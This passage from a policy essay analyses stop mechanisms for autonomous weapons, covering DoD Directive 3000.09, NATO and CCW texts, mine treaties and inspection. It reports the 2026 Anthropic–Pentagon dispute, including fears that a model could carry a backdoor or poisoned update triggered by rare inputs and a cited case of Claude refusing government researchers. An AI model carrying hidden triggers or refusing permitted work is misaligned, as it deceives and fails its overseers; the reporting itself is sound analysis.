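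The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said that the aircraft had no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence said that the F-35 wasn't a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the idea. All three governments were selling the aircraft or had committed to buying it, so their denials aren't independent proof, but nobody has publicly shown that a remote switch exists.

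Foreign operators of the F-35 do depend on American support. The jet's sensors use mission data files to help identify enemy radars and other threats, and laboratories in the United States prepare these files for most foreign operators. Maintenance runs on American-controlled logistics software, and spare parts come from a shared international supply. If Washington withheld all of this, the jets could still fly at first, but over weeks or months fewer would be fit to fly, and those that flew would recognise new threats less well. A supplier can weaken a fleet by withholding support, but it can't stop an attack already under way by doing so.

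### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American courts examined a similar claim about a language model in 2026. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes the memo behind the designation, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model was a "black box" that might contain backdoors. In a later declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

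In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In the California case, it submitted evidence that it only supplies the model and can't access, change or shut down the deployed copy, or see what users type into it. The copy doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The contract terms were only promises by the customer, with no technical means of enforcement.

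The Pentagon didn't rebut that evidence but changed its argument. A week after the declaration about a shutdown, Michael filed another that discussed only the risk in updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and the threat was a "poisoned" new version. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge observed that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, but found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would.

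A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, upholding a separate designation under another statute by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also accepted the Pentagon's concern that the model itself might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. It cited an occasion when Claude had refused to answer a government agency's researchers. According to the California order, the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked promptly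 to fix the problem.

The majority held that the law required no malicious intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November.

So the claim of a remote off switch didn't hold up in either case. The concern about training and updates is harder to dismiss, because a supplier could train a model to behave normally until it receives a rare input that testers might never try. Any supplier could do this, but that isn't evidence that a particular one has.

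If a poisoned vision network kept outputting "fire" after a stop, the Plover's gate would still block the signal, but the gate couldn't make a network attack a target. If the supplier had trained the network to steer wide of vehicles with a certain marking, the Plover would miss them, and its crew might attribute the misses to wind. An army can keep the network it has tested and refuse automatic updates. That prevents later changes but doesn't remove a flaw that was there from the start.

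### Removal by the owner

The army that owns a weapon has more power over its killswitch than any enemy or supplier, because it holds the keys and the drawings, employs the technicians, and can order the next batch without the switch.

A military can also leave a safeguard in place and make it useless. Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the Air Force set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so they wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with a different kind of launch control. If Blair was right about the zeros, an inspector who checked only that the lock was installed would have found nothing wrong.

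A stop built into fixed hardware takes longer to remove than one in software. If the Plover's stop were a software check, one technician could write an update without it, load it onto thousands of drones, and restore the original before an inspection. To defeat a gate inside the fuze, someone has to open each drone and bridge the connection. If that takes ten minutes per drone, 100,000 drones take about 16,700 hours, or about a year's work for eight people. An army at war could easily spare eight people. Manufacturers can make removal harder by sealing the gate into the same block as the firing circuit, so that cutting it out ruins the fuze, but the army could still buy a different fuze.

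Hardware helps more with detection. An inspector can send a stop command to a Plover with its warhead removed and measure whether the firing circuit goes dead. If crews have bypassed the gate in 5% of a large stock, an inspector who tests 59 randomly chosen drones has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bypassed gate. A software check can pass the same test and be removed the next day. Wreckage may also show whether a gate was present, just as the missing antennas on the Molniyas suggested that nobody could have called them off.

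Checking that the switch still works requires access to the weapon. An army's own safety officers could test drones at the depot and again at the front, where crews have the strongest reasons to disconnect the switch. Outside inspectors would need the owner's consent or a treaty that provides for inspection.

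## What armed forces require of their own weapons

An army is able to remove a killswitch from its weapons, but it can also adopt rules that oblige it to keep one. The American rules are among the most detailed that are public. Several of them require the ability to stop a weapon, but none specifies how the stop should work.

### Directive 3000.09

The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not to mines or to munitions that an operator steers by hand.

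Its strictest rule on stopping requires a weapon to complete its attack within the period and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. A jammed weapon can't obtain input, so it has to break off by itself. A Plover in search mode could comply using a clock and a map boundary. But the rule doesn't prevent an attack on a wrong target inside the intended area, and it allows a 40-minute search if the commander intends one.

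The directive also requires controls with "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". This covers what the operator sees and does, but not how the system carries out the command. A Plover whose stop button sends a message to the vision computer would comply, and so would one with a gate. The rule also doesn't require deactivation to be possible after launch. The directive classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous weapons, and many of them can't receive any command after launch.

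By definition, only an "operator-supervised" weapon must let its operators end an attack. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it is fielded. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. This exemption gives builders some incentive to make their weapons operator-supervised. The Plover searches for vehicles to attack, so its search mode would need approval at both stages even with a stop button.

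The Department of Defense requires "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, in proportion to the harm that unauthorized parties could do by interfering with the weapon. The original 2012 directive referred instead to losing control of the weapon to such parties. "Interfering" suits a killswitch better, because an enemy who blocks or forges a stop command interferes with the weapon without taking control of it.

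Another change loosened the directive. The 2012 version prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and attacking targets that an operator hadn't already chosen if they lost communications. The 2023 version doesn't contain that rule, so it is wrong to cite it as a current requirement. The definitions preserve some of its effect. A Plover that began choosing its own targets whenever its link dropped would have an autonomous mode and therefore need senior approval, but once approved, it could do what the old rule prohibited.

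The directive requires further testing of any change made after the initial operational tests, including retraining of the weapon's network, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy software. These two requirements conflict if the stop command passes through the network, but not if a separate gate handles it.

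### Waivers, the 2026 rewrite and Congress

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The design rules would apply even then, so a Plover fielded under a waiver would still have to break off an attack it couldn't complete in time. But the three officials from outside the programme who verify this in the senior review would not be involved. Only the service that wants the weapon and the department's testers would check it.

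Section 1061 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and its expected duration (CustomsMobile, *10 USC 130g*, 2025). According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the section also added legal reviews to an earlier provision on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. Neither measure requires the Pentagon to be able to stop a weapon.

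The directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

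The memorandum suggests what a new version would have to contain. It requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That definition is broad enough to cover both recalling a diving Plover and sending its developers a bug report. The memorandum is much stricter about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could still build the Plover's gate under this policy, but it would have to hand over the stop keys and keep no copies.

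American targeting doctrine is moving towards weapons that rely more heavily on a working stop command. A revision approved in April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed for a report carried by NDTV, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current systems, according to the revision, a human initiates the action. If AI initiates it instead, people can no longer prevent a bad attack just by doing nothing; they would have to stop it. The revision also warns that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

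Some members of Congress want the law to require that weapons can be stopped. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require weapons to have methods for "intervention or termination" and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill goes further than the directive because it applies to the weapon itself, not just its controls. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that commanders would have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force.

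The definition of that phrase is weaker than it sounds. In U.S. Senate bill S.4682, it includes the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force", which guarantees human responsibility "when appropriate given system design". Because of the "or", a lawyer could argue that supervision alone is enough. The condition about system design might also excuse a drone designed without a receiver. Committee wording often changes before a bill becomes law, and both phrases would be worth changing.

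A House proposal would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI that plans operations, develops targets or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The proposal concerns software that advises people on the use of force, such as the language models in command systems.

### The governability principles

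In February 2020 the US defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for military AI, and the 2023 directive applies them to weapons. The "governable" principle commits the Pentagon to building AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest that current American law or policy comes to a general duty to fit a killswitch.

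The principle has two gaps. First, it covers only unintended behaviour. If a commander hears of a ceasefire while a Plover is diving at the vehicle its operator marked, the principle doesn't apply, because the weapon is working as intended, even though everyone involved wants it to stop. Second, grounding the remaining 199 Plovers after one has hit an ambulance would probably satisfy the words "deactivate deployed systems". That would be sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented the strike on the ambulance.

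NATO adopted a very similar principle, "governability", in October 2021. It calls for the ability to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour. These steps are only examples, so each member is free to choose a different one.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that the United States launched in 2023, was softened in the same way, in public. The February version called on states to build in the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave. The November version, which more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for "appropriate safeguards" against failures and mentions "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems" as one example of how to respond. A looser text is easier to sign, and those states did at least agree publicly that a military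 should be able to respond when its AI goes wrong.

### The United Kingdom

British policy requires human control in general terms. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI principles require "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life. The same policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement could mean choosing the target, setting limits before launch, or monitoring the weapon and being ready to stop it, and the phrase doesn't specify which of these a given weapon needs. JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the ministry published in November 2024, turns the 2022 principles into duties for project teams and senior officers.

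By mid-2026 some defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. One of them argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

No longer requiring a person to choose the target wouldn't by itself remove the duty to keep control of the weapon afterwards. That duty would matter far more, because a stop command would be a person's only chance to correct the choice. But the jamming that makes the change attractive also blocks stop commands, so British ministers who relaxed the rule would need to say what would replace a stop command when the link is down.

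### Four tests

Each of these texts can be checked for whether it requires a stop, whether the stop must be independent of the learned model, whether there is a figure for how reliable the stop has to be, and whether anyone can waive the requirement. The table adds RCC 319, the test ranges' standard for flight termination, for comparison.

| Text | Must a stop exist? | Independent of the model? | Reliability figure? | Waiver? |
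|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes for functions and for AI that misbehaves, but not clearly after launch | Not required | None | Senior review only |
| NATO principle (2021) | Some means of response, such as deactivation | Not required | None | Not addressed |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Given as an example | Not required | None | Not legally binding |
| RCC 319 | Yes, in flight | Separate from the flight computer | 0.999 at 95% confidence | Ranges may tailor the rules |

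American rules are thus much stricter about a missile on a test range than about the same missile in a war. Some of that difference is justified, because a range has no jammers and the people under the flight path are the government's own citizens and staff. But neither reason explains why the rules let a combat weapon's stop command pass through its vision network.

The Department of Defense directive lacks a reliability figure partly because it delegates the matter. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that isn't AI. A gate is one of those parts, so the under secretary could set a reliability figure for it, and require it to be separate from the network, without changing the directive.

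### Whether the wording should stay flexible

Defenders of flexible wording can point out that the directive covers gun turrets, ships' defences, ground robots and missiles. A rule that every weapon must obey a stop command until impact would outlaw fire-and-forget missiles that armies have used for decades. No single kind of stop suits every weapon. The directive therefore leaves the detail to other documents, such as Military Standard 882E, which programmes use to rank hazards by severity and likelihood and decide which risks to accept. The fuze standards add their own requirements.

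A single reliability figure for the whole stop channel could also do harm, because even a perfect gate can't make up for a jammed link. An army required to meet 99.9% would have to give up the weapon or test it where nobody was jamming. A more useful requirement would set a figure for the equipment between the antenna and the fuze, with a separate rule for link loss.

Critics argue that such flexible wording may not bind anyone. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the directive never defines its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the 2023 revision showed the department was serious about having policies, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and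 security risks. Breaking Defense observed in *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 and still didn't forbid any type of autonomous weapon.

Writing the directive into law would answer the objection that it can be rewritten, but not the objection that it is vague. An expert named Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that codifying it was necessary but not enough, and that oversight needed more specific rules to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial". In the same article, Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, argued that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. One of those decisions is how to route the stop command. A commander who receives 200 Plovers with the stop wired through the vision computer can't change that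 in the field and may not know about it.

The argument from variety is strong for the kind of stop and the safe state, which differ from one weapon to the next, but much weaker for independence. A single rule, "No stop command may depend on the output of a learned model", would apply equally well to a turret, a ground robot and a drone. It wouldn't require a stop in weapons that have none, such as fire-and-forget missiles, and engineers could still decide whether the weapon should climb, brake or disarm. It would probably require some extra hardware on the cheapest drones, where the stop and the network now share a computer.

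## How treaty drafters have written the duty to stop a weapon

A government can't change a treaty on its own, as it can its own directive. States have been writing duties to stop weapons into treaties since 1907. The first ones covered mines and torpedoes, which nobody could call back after release, so the treaties required that these weapons disable themselves.

### Mines, torpedoes and cluster munitions

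Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 sank neutral ships during and after the fighting. In response, Hague Convention VIII of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. This limit works much like a link-loss timer on a drone, which also starts when control is lost. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed. The convention set no limit on how many mines could fail to become harmless, and it assigned nobody to check.

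In 1996, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) added numerical limits on how many mines may fail to disable themselves. The CCW dates from 1980, now has 128 parties and decides by consensus. For anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft, the protocol allows at most 10% of activated mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup called self-deactivation, in which an essential part, such as the battery, runs out permanently. With both mechanisms, at most one activated mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

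So if an army scatters 10,000 mines, at most 1,000 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 10 may still work after 120 days. If the first mechanism misses all 1,000, the backup must disable at least 990 of them, a failure rate of no more than 1%.

Because the second limit applies to both mechanisms together, designers must account for faults that disable both. Suppose 5% of the mines that fail to self-destruct have damage that also defeats the backup. That leaves 50 live mines, plus about 10 more in which the backup fails independently, so the total is six times the limit. The battery is a good choice of backup because a flat battery may prevent the mine from destroying itself, but it also leaves the mine unable to fire.

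The protocol still allows all 10,000 mines to be live for a month, and it let states postpone the technical requirements for up to nine years. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties to it, so some states that now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons have already accepted a numerical duty of this kind.

The M85 is an Israeli submunition, a bomblet that a shell or rocket releases by the dozen. One version has a self-destruct fuze, and supporters put that version's failure rate at about 1% or lower. After Israel used it in southern Lebanon in 2006, King, Dullum and Østern studied the strike sites and reported in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) that about 10% had failed to explode. For a shell carrying 49 bomblets, that means about five duds per shell instead of one for every two shells. They argued that test-range results were a poor guide to what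 happens in combat.

Britain had wanted to keep the M85 as a safer kind of cluster munition, but gave it up in May 2008 as negotiators in Dublin were finishing the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The treaty bans cluster munitions regardless of their failure rate. Its definition excludes munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than 4 kg, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The usual example is Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that look for vehicles with their own sensors. The treaty therefore already requires some weapons that find their own targets to have two built-in ways to destroy or disable themselves.

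### China's criterion and the 2023 draft articles

China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It says an unacceptable weapon has five characteristics: it is lethal enough, it acts without human intervention during the whole task, it kills indiscriminately, it can learn by itself beyond what people expect, and nobody can stop it after it starts, which the paper calls "impossibility for termination".

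A weapon seems to be unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, so almost any stop command takes it out of that category. A Plover that received only one stop command in ten could still be terminated, and so wouldn't be unacceptable. The test for an acceptable weapon is far stricter, because people must be able to suspend it at any time. The Plover fails that test because a jammer can block the command. It would therefore fall into neither category, as would most real weapons that have a receiver.

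The United States and partners including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom took another approach in their 2023 draft articles, which they based on existing law. The articles list self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms among the ways to limit a weapon's effects. Self-neutralisation makes a munition inoperable without destroying it. These terms come from the mine protocol, and none of the mechanisms needs a command from an operator.

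### The clause of December 2025

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) of the CCW parties worked on a draft text about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, includes both ideas, a human who can stop the weapon and a weapon that stops itself. Section III, paragraph 7D asks states to make LAWS capable of deactivation "in a timely manner" and/or to build in a way for the weapons to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

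The clause covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. In the Plover's normal mode, the operator marks one vehicle, so the clause probably wouldn't apply even if the drone had no receiver. It would apply in search mode. The chair later confirmed this distinction, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026. A formation that the attackers themselves have identified counts as a specific group of targets, but a class of targets from which the weapon chooses does not.

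For a search-mode Plover, the words "and/or" decide almost everything, because a manufacturer may choose either half of the clause.

| Version of the Plover | Can an operator stop it? | Does it satisfy 7D? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button with a gate, plus a timer that disarms the warhead | Yes, if the link works | Yes |
| Stop button that feeds the vision network | Only if the network responds | Probably |
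| No receiver, self-destructs after 40 minutes | No | Yes |
| No receiver, and its fuze goes dead when the battery runs out | No | Arguably |

The last row depends on what self-deactivation means. The rolling text doesn't define it, but Amended Protocol II does, and gives a battery running out as an example. On that reading, a drone that nobody can contact satisfies the clause just because its battery will run out. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia could have complied without an antenna if it had a timer or a suitable battery.

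A built-in limit may be the only stop that works for a torpedo under water or a jammed drone, because either may have no way to receive a command. This is a decent reason for allowing the alternative, but it supports requiring the built-in limit in every weapon and the remote stop wherever a receiver is practical. The mine protocol and the cluster munitions treaty both require two mechanisms for the weapons they single out, while the rolling text requires only one.

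The clause sets no time limit for "timely". A minute might be timely for a ship's gun, but a diving Plover needs a stop within seconds. The clause also doesn't specify who must be able to deactivate the weapon, set a failure rate, or require the command to bypass the learned model. The sentence that introduces it uses "should". A later paragraph adds that states "must" take the measures into account in design, development and use, which obliges them to consider a stop but not to fit one.

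Negotiators could fill these gaps with the methods of the mine protocol. A clause might read: "No stop command may depend on the output of a learned model. No more than one in 1,000 weapons that receive a valid stop command may still be able to fire one second later. A weapon that has had no contact with its operator for ten minutes must disarm itself, with no more than one failure in 1,000." The figures are illustrative. The second sentence counts only commands that arrive, because jamming could otherwise make the limit impossible to meet. The third covers weapons that jamming cuts off. Negotiators would still have to decide whether to allow weapons that have no receiver.

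Paragraph 7C of the rolling text also matters for stopping a weapon, though it doesn't mention stopping. Under it, states should ensure that a system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning while it operates. A time limit or a boundary on the map is a mission parameter. If the Plover's software could extend a five-minute search to forty minutes because it hadn't found a target, the timer would no longer guarantee that the search ends after five minutes. A ten-second extension is surely allowed, but the word "significantly" leaves it unclear whether a two-minute one is. A timer in separate hardware that the software can't reset would avoid the question.

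Under paragraph 7B, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks. These limits would still apply if a stop command couldn't reach the weapon.

### What happened to the clause in 2026

According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new rolling text on 5 June, put it into a draft final report on 7 July, and suggested further changes on 11 August, all before the final session. The paragraph numbers changed each time.

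| Draft | Where the measures stood | What is known about the stop clause |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Section III, 7A to 7E | Full wording, with "and/or" |
| 5 June and 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 36(a) to (d) | Still there |
| 11 August | Paragraph 38(a) to (d) | Still there when delegates debated it on 1 September |
| 3 September | Paragraph 37, with one measure split in two | The chair announced no deletion |
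| Final report, 4 September | Paragraph 36 | Unconfirmed |

By July, drafters had already dropped one measure, paragraph 7E, which would have limited LAWS to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted part of it restored. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that a tank or a warship is much less likely to turn out to be civilian at the moment of the strike than a bus that soldiers borrowed for a day. Limiting LAWS to targets like tanks and warships would reduce the number of attacks that need to be stopped. The ICRC also asked states to keep the four remaining measures as detailed as they were.

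A machine-made United Nations (2026) transcript records the fullest debate, held on 1 September. Italy wanted to keep the stop clause as additional protection. Human Rights Watch also asked the group to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in the text, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called all four measures crucial. Cuba went further and proposed adding the capacity for human intervention, correction or deactivation to the main paragraph on control, where it would have been harder to treat as one example among several.

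The United States doubted that the measures on mission parameters and on stopping the weapon were always necessary to comply with the rules on attacks. It preferred a longer list from which each state could choose. South Korea saw the measures as examples that needn't all apply in every situation, and Türkiye welcomed wording that made the list illustrative. Ireland objected that if the measures became optional, the text would only restate existing law.

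The American argument has some force. For decades, armies have lawfully used missiles that nobody can recall, so existing law can't require a remote stop in every weapon. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does require an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or is specially protected. The ICRC considers a similar duty, to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack, binding on all states as customary law. A duty to do what is feasible is weakest for a weapon built without a receiver, because nobody can stop it after launch. A rule about weapon design would close that gap, but it would be new law, which is more or less what the United States was resisting.

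Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", which would have had the same result without mentioning a switch. A search-mode Plover without a receiver would fail this test however good its timer was. Ireland said that it wasn't asking for constant direct control and that states already met the standard in practice. The second claim is doubtful because many weapons in Ukraine are built to continue after they lose their link.

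The chair had suggested dropping a phrase that limited the clause on mission parameters to weapons "active in an operational context". Türkiye wanted the phrase back, arguing that a weapon under jamming or cyber-attack must retain enough autonomy to defend itself, navigate safely and complete its mission. As an alternative, it suggested letting a human authorise the later use of a modified system instead of every modification. The chair also dropped the explicit limit on the number of attacks. Portugal and Ireland opposed the change, while Italy supported it because it didn't think counting attacks was an effective form of control.

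On 3 September the chair presented another draft. In his overview that morning, he said he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons, but he didn't mention removing the stop clause (United Nations, 2026). He had also split one measure in two for clarity and now used the word "material" to describe the changes a system may not make to its own mission. That afternoon India still wanted more discussion of the measures, and Norway warned that the group had a "razor-thin landing zone" and might not be able to accept a weaker text (United Nations, 2026).

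The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September, according to Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The agreed text wasn't public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the deal the next day, according to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, has since listed the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The wording of that document could not be found, so whether the stop clause survived, and in what words, is unconfirmed.

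The indirect evidence suggests, on balance, that the stop clause survived. The chair announced one deletion and would probably have announced another, particularly of a clause that several delegations had defended two days earlier. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye cited the clause on mission parameters as 36(d). That clause had been 36(c) before the chair split a measure, so the stop clause would have become 36(e). However, a late cut is quite possible, because the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting records Austria complaining that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

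Even if the clause stayed in the text, it isn't binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. Türkiye also listed several paragraphs that use "must", but not the paragraph containing the measures. The list wasn't exhaustive, so the omission is only weak evidence that the measures remained recommendations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

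The experts left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to spend two more years elaborating an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the parties chose the less committal "elaborate".

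At the previous Review Conference in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations, and the parties settled for ten days of talks on "possible measures". In 2026 the parties at least have an agreed set of elements and a deadline.

Most states wanted much more. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. In October, 163 states had backed a call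 in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. The CCW decides by consensus, so one state that persists in objecting can block an agreement.

Russia had set out its position in September. It considered existing law fully applicable, saw no convincing case for further restrictions or bans, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Under that approach, an army could decide that a timer was sufficient control. American delegates had argued more narrowly that control and human judgement help to implement the law but aren't legal standards themselves. On either view, a state could field a weapon with no stop command without breaking any rule specifically about stopping.

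The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate and repeated its call for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people matters for killswitches because a soldier can surrender in a second, and few operators could notice and stop the weapon in time. A tank rarely becomes a protected target while a weapon is diving at it. The ICRC would rather prohibit weapons that target people than rely on an operator to stop them.

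*Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026), a study of these negotiations, finds that several great powers consistently oppose new rules and that weaker states form coalitions in response. Together, this opposition and the coalitions hinder the mutual concessions that consensus rules are supposed to encourage. Such talks predictably produce wording like "and/or", since each side can interpret the clause as supporting the option it prefers.

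States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No single state could then veto a requirement for a remote stop, a timer and independence from the model. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one. A weak clause that binds the large military powers might affect more weapons than a strong clause they reject, although no binding clause of either kind currently exists.

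### Could inspectors check a killswitch?

The CCW has few ways to check compliance. Under Amended Protocol II, parties report each year on what they have done to meet its technical requirements, and they consult one another if problems arise, but no inspector tests their mines. In the rolling text, each state reviews its own weapons and investigates its own incidents.

Governments are also reluctant to open up their software. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. If a weapon's stop command passes through its vision network, inspectors cannot verify the stop without access to that network, which such a refusal would deny them.

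Inspectors can check a gate without seeing inside the network. They would take a Plover with its warhead removed, replace the vision computer with a small box that constantly sends "fire", and then send a stop command. If the firing circuit goes dead, the stop doesn't depend on the network. Repeating the test with the box sending "hold", and running both versions with the stop off, covers all four combinations of the gate's inputs. The owner can load a test key, so the inspectors learn nothing about the keys used in combat.

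Timers are even easier to check. An inspector can watch a drone's ten-minute timer run out, but can't quickly confirm that a mine will be inactive after 120 days. Measuring reliability takes longer. Ten tests on each of 300 drones give 3,000 trials. If none fails, that is enough to support a failure rate of one in 1,000, though repeated tests of one drone aren't fully independent. Inspectors also can't reproduce the dive, the jamming and the worn parts of combat use, and the M85 showed how much test and combat results can differ.

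Inspectors would find it harder to confirm that the drones they see are the ones the army will use. Numbered seals on the fuze would show at the next inspection whether anyone had removed a gate, but they can't reveal a second batch built without gates in an undeclared factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" to look for hidden sites, but no party demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. An undeclared drone workshop would be harder to find than a chemical plant, since the parts are cheap, small and mostly civilian.

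Once a war starts, inspectors are unlikely to get in, so the evidence has to come from the battlefield. This worked for the M85 because a bomblet that fails to destroy itself stays on the ground, where people can count it. A failed stop command leaves no such trace, since the drone explodes just as it would have if nobody had pressed the button. Ground stations could record when an operator sent a stop and what the drone did next, and a treaty could require armies to keep those records, but investigators would still depend on the army to hand them over.
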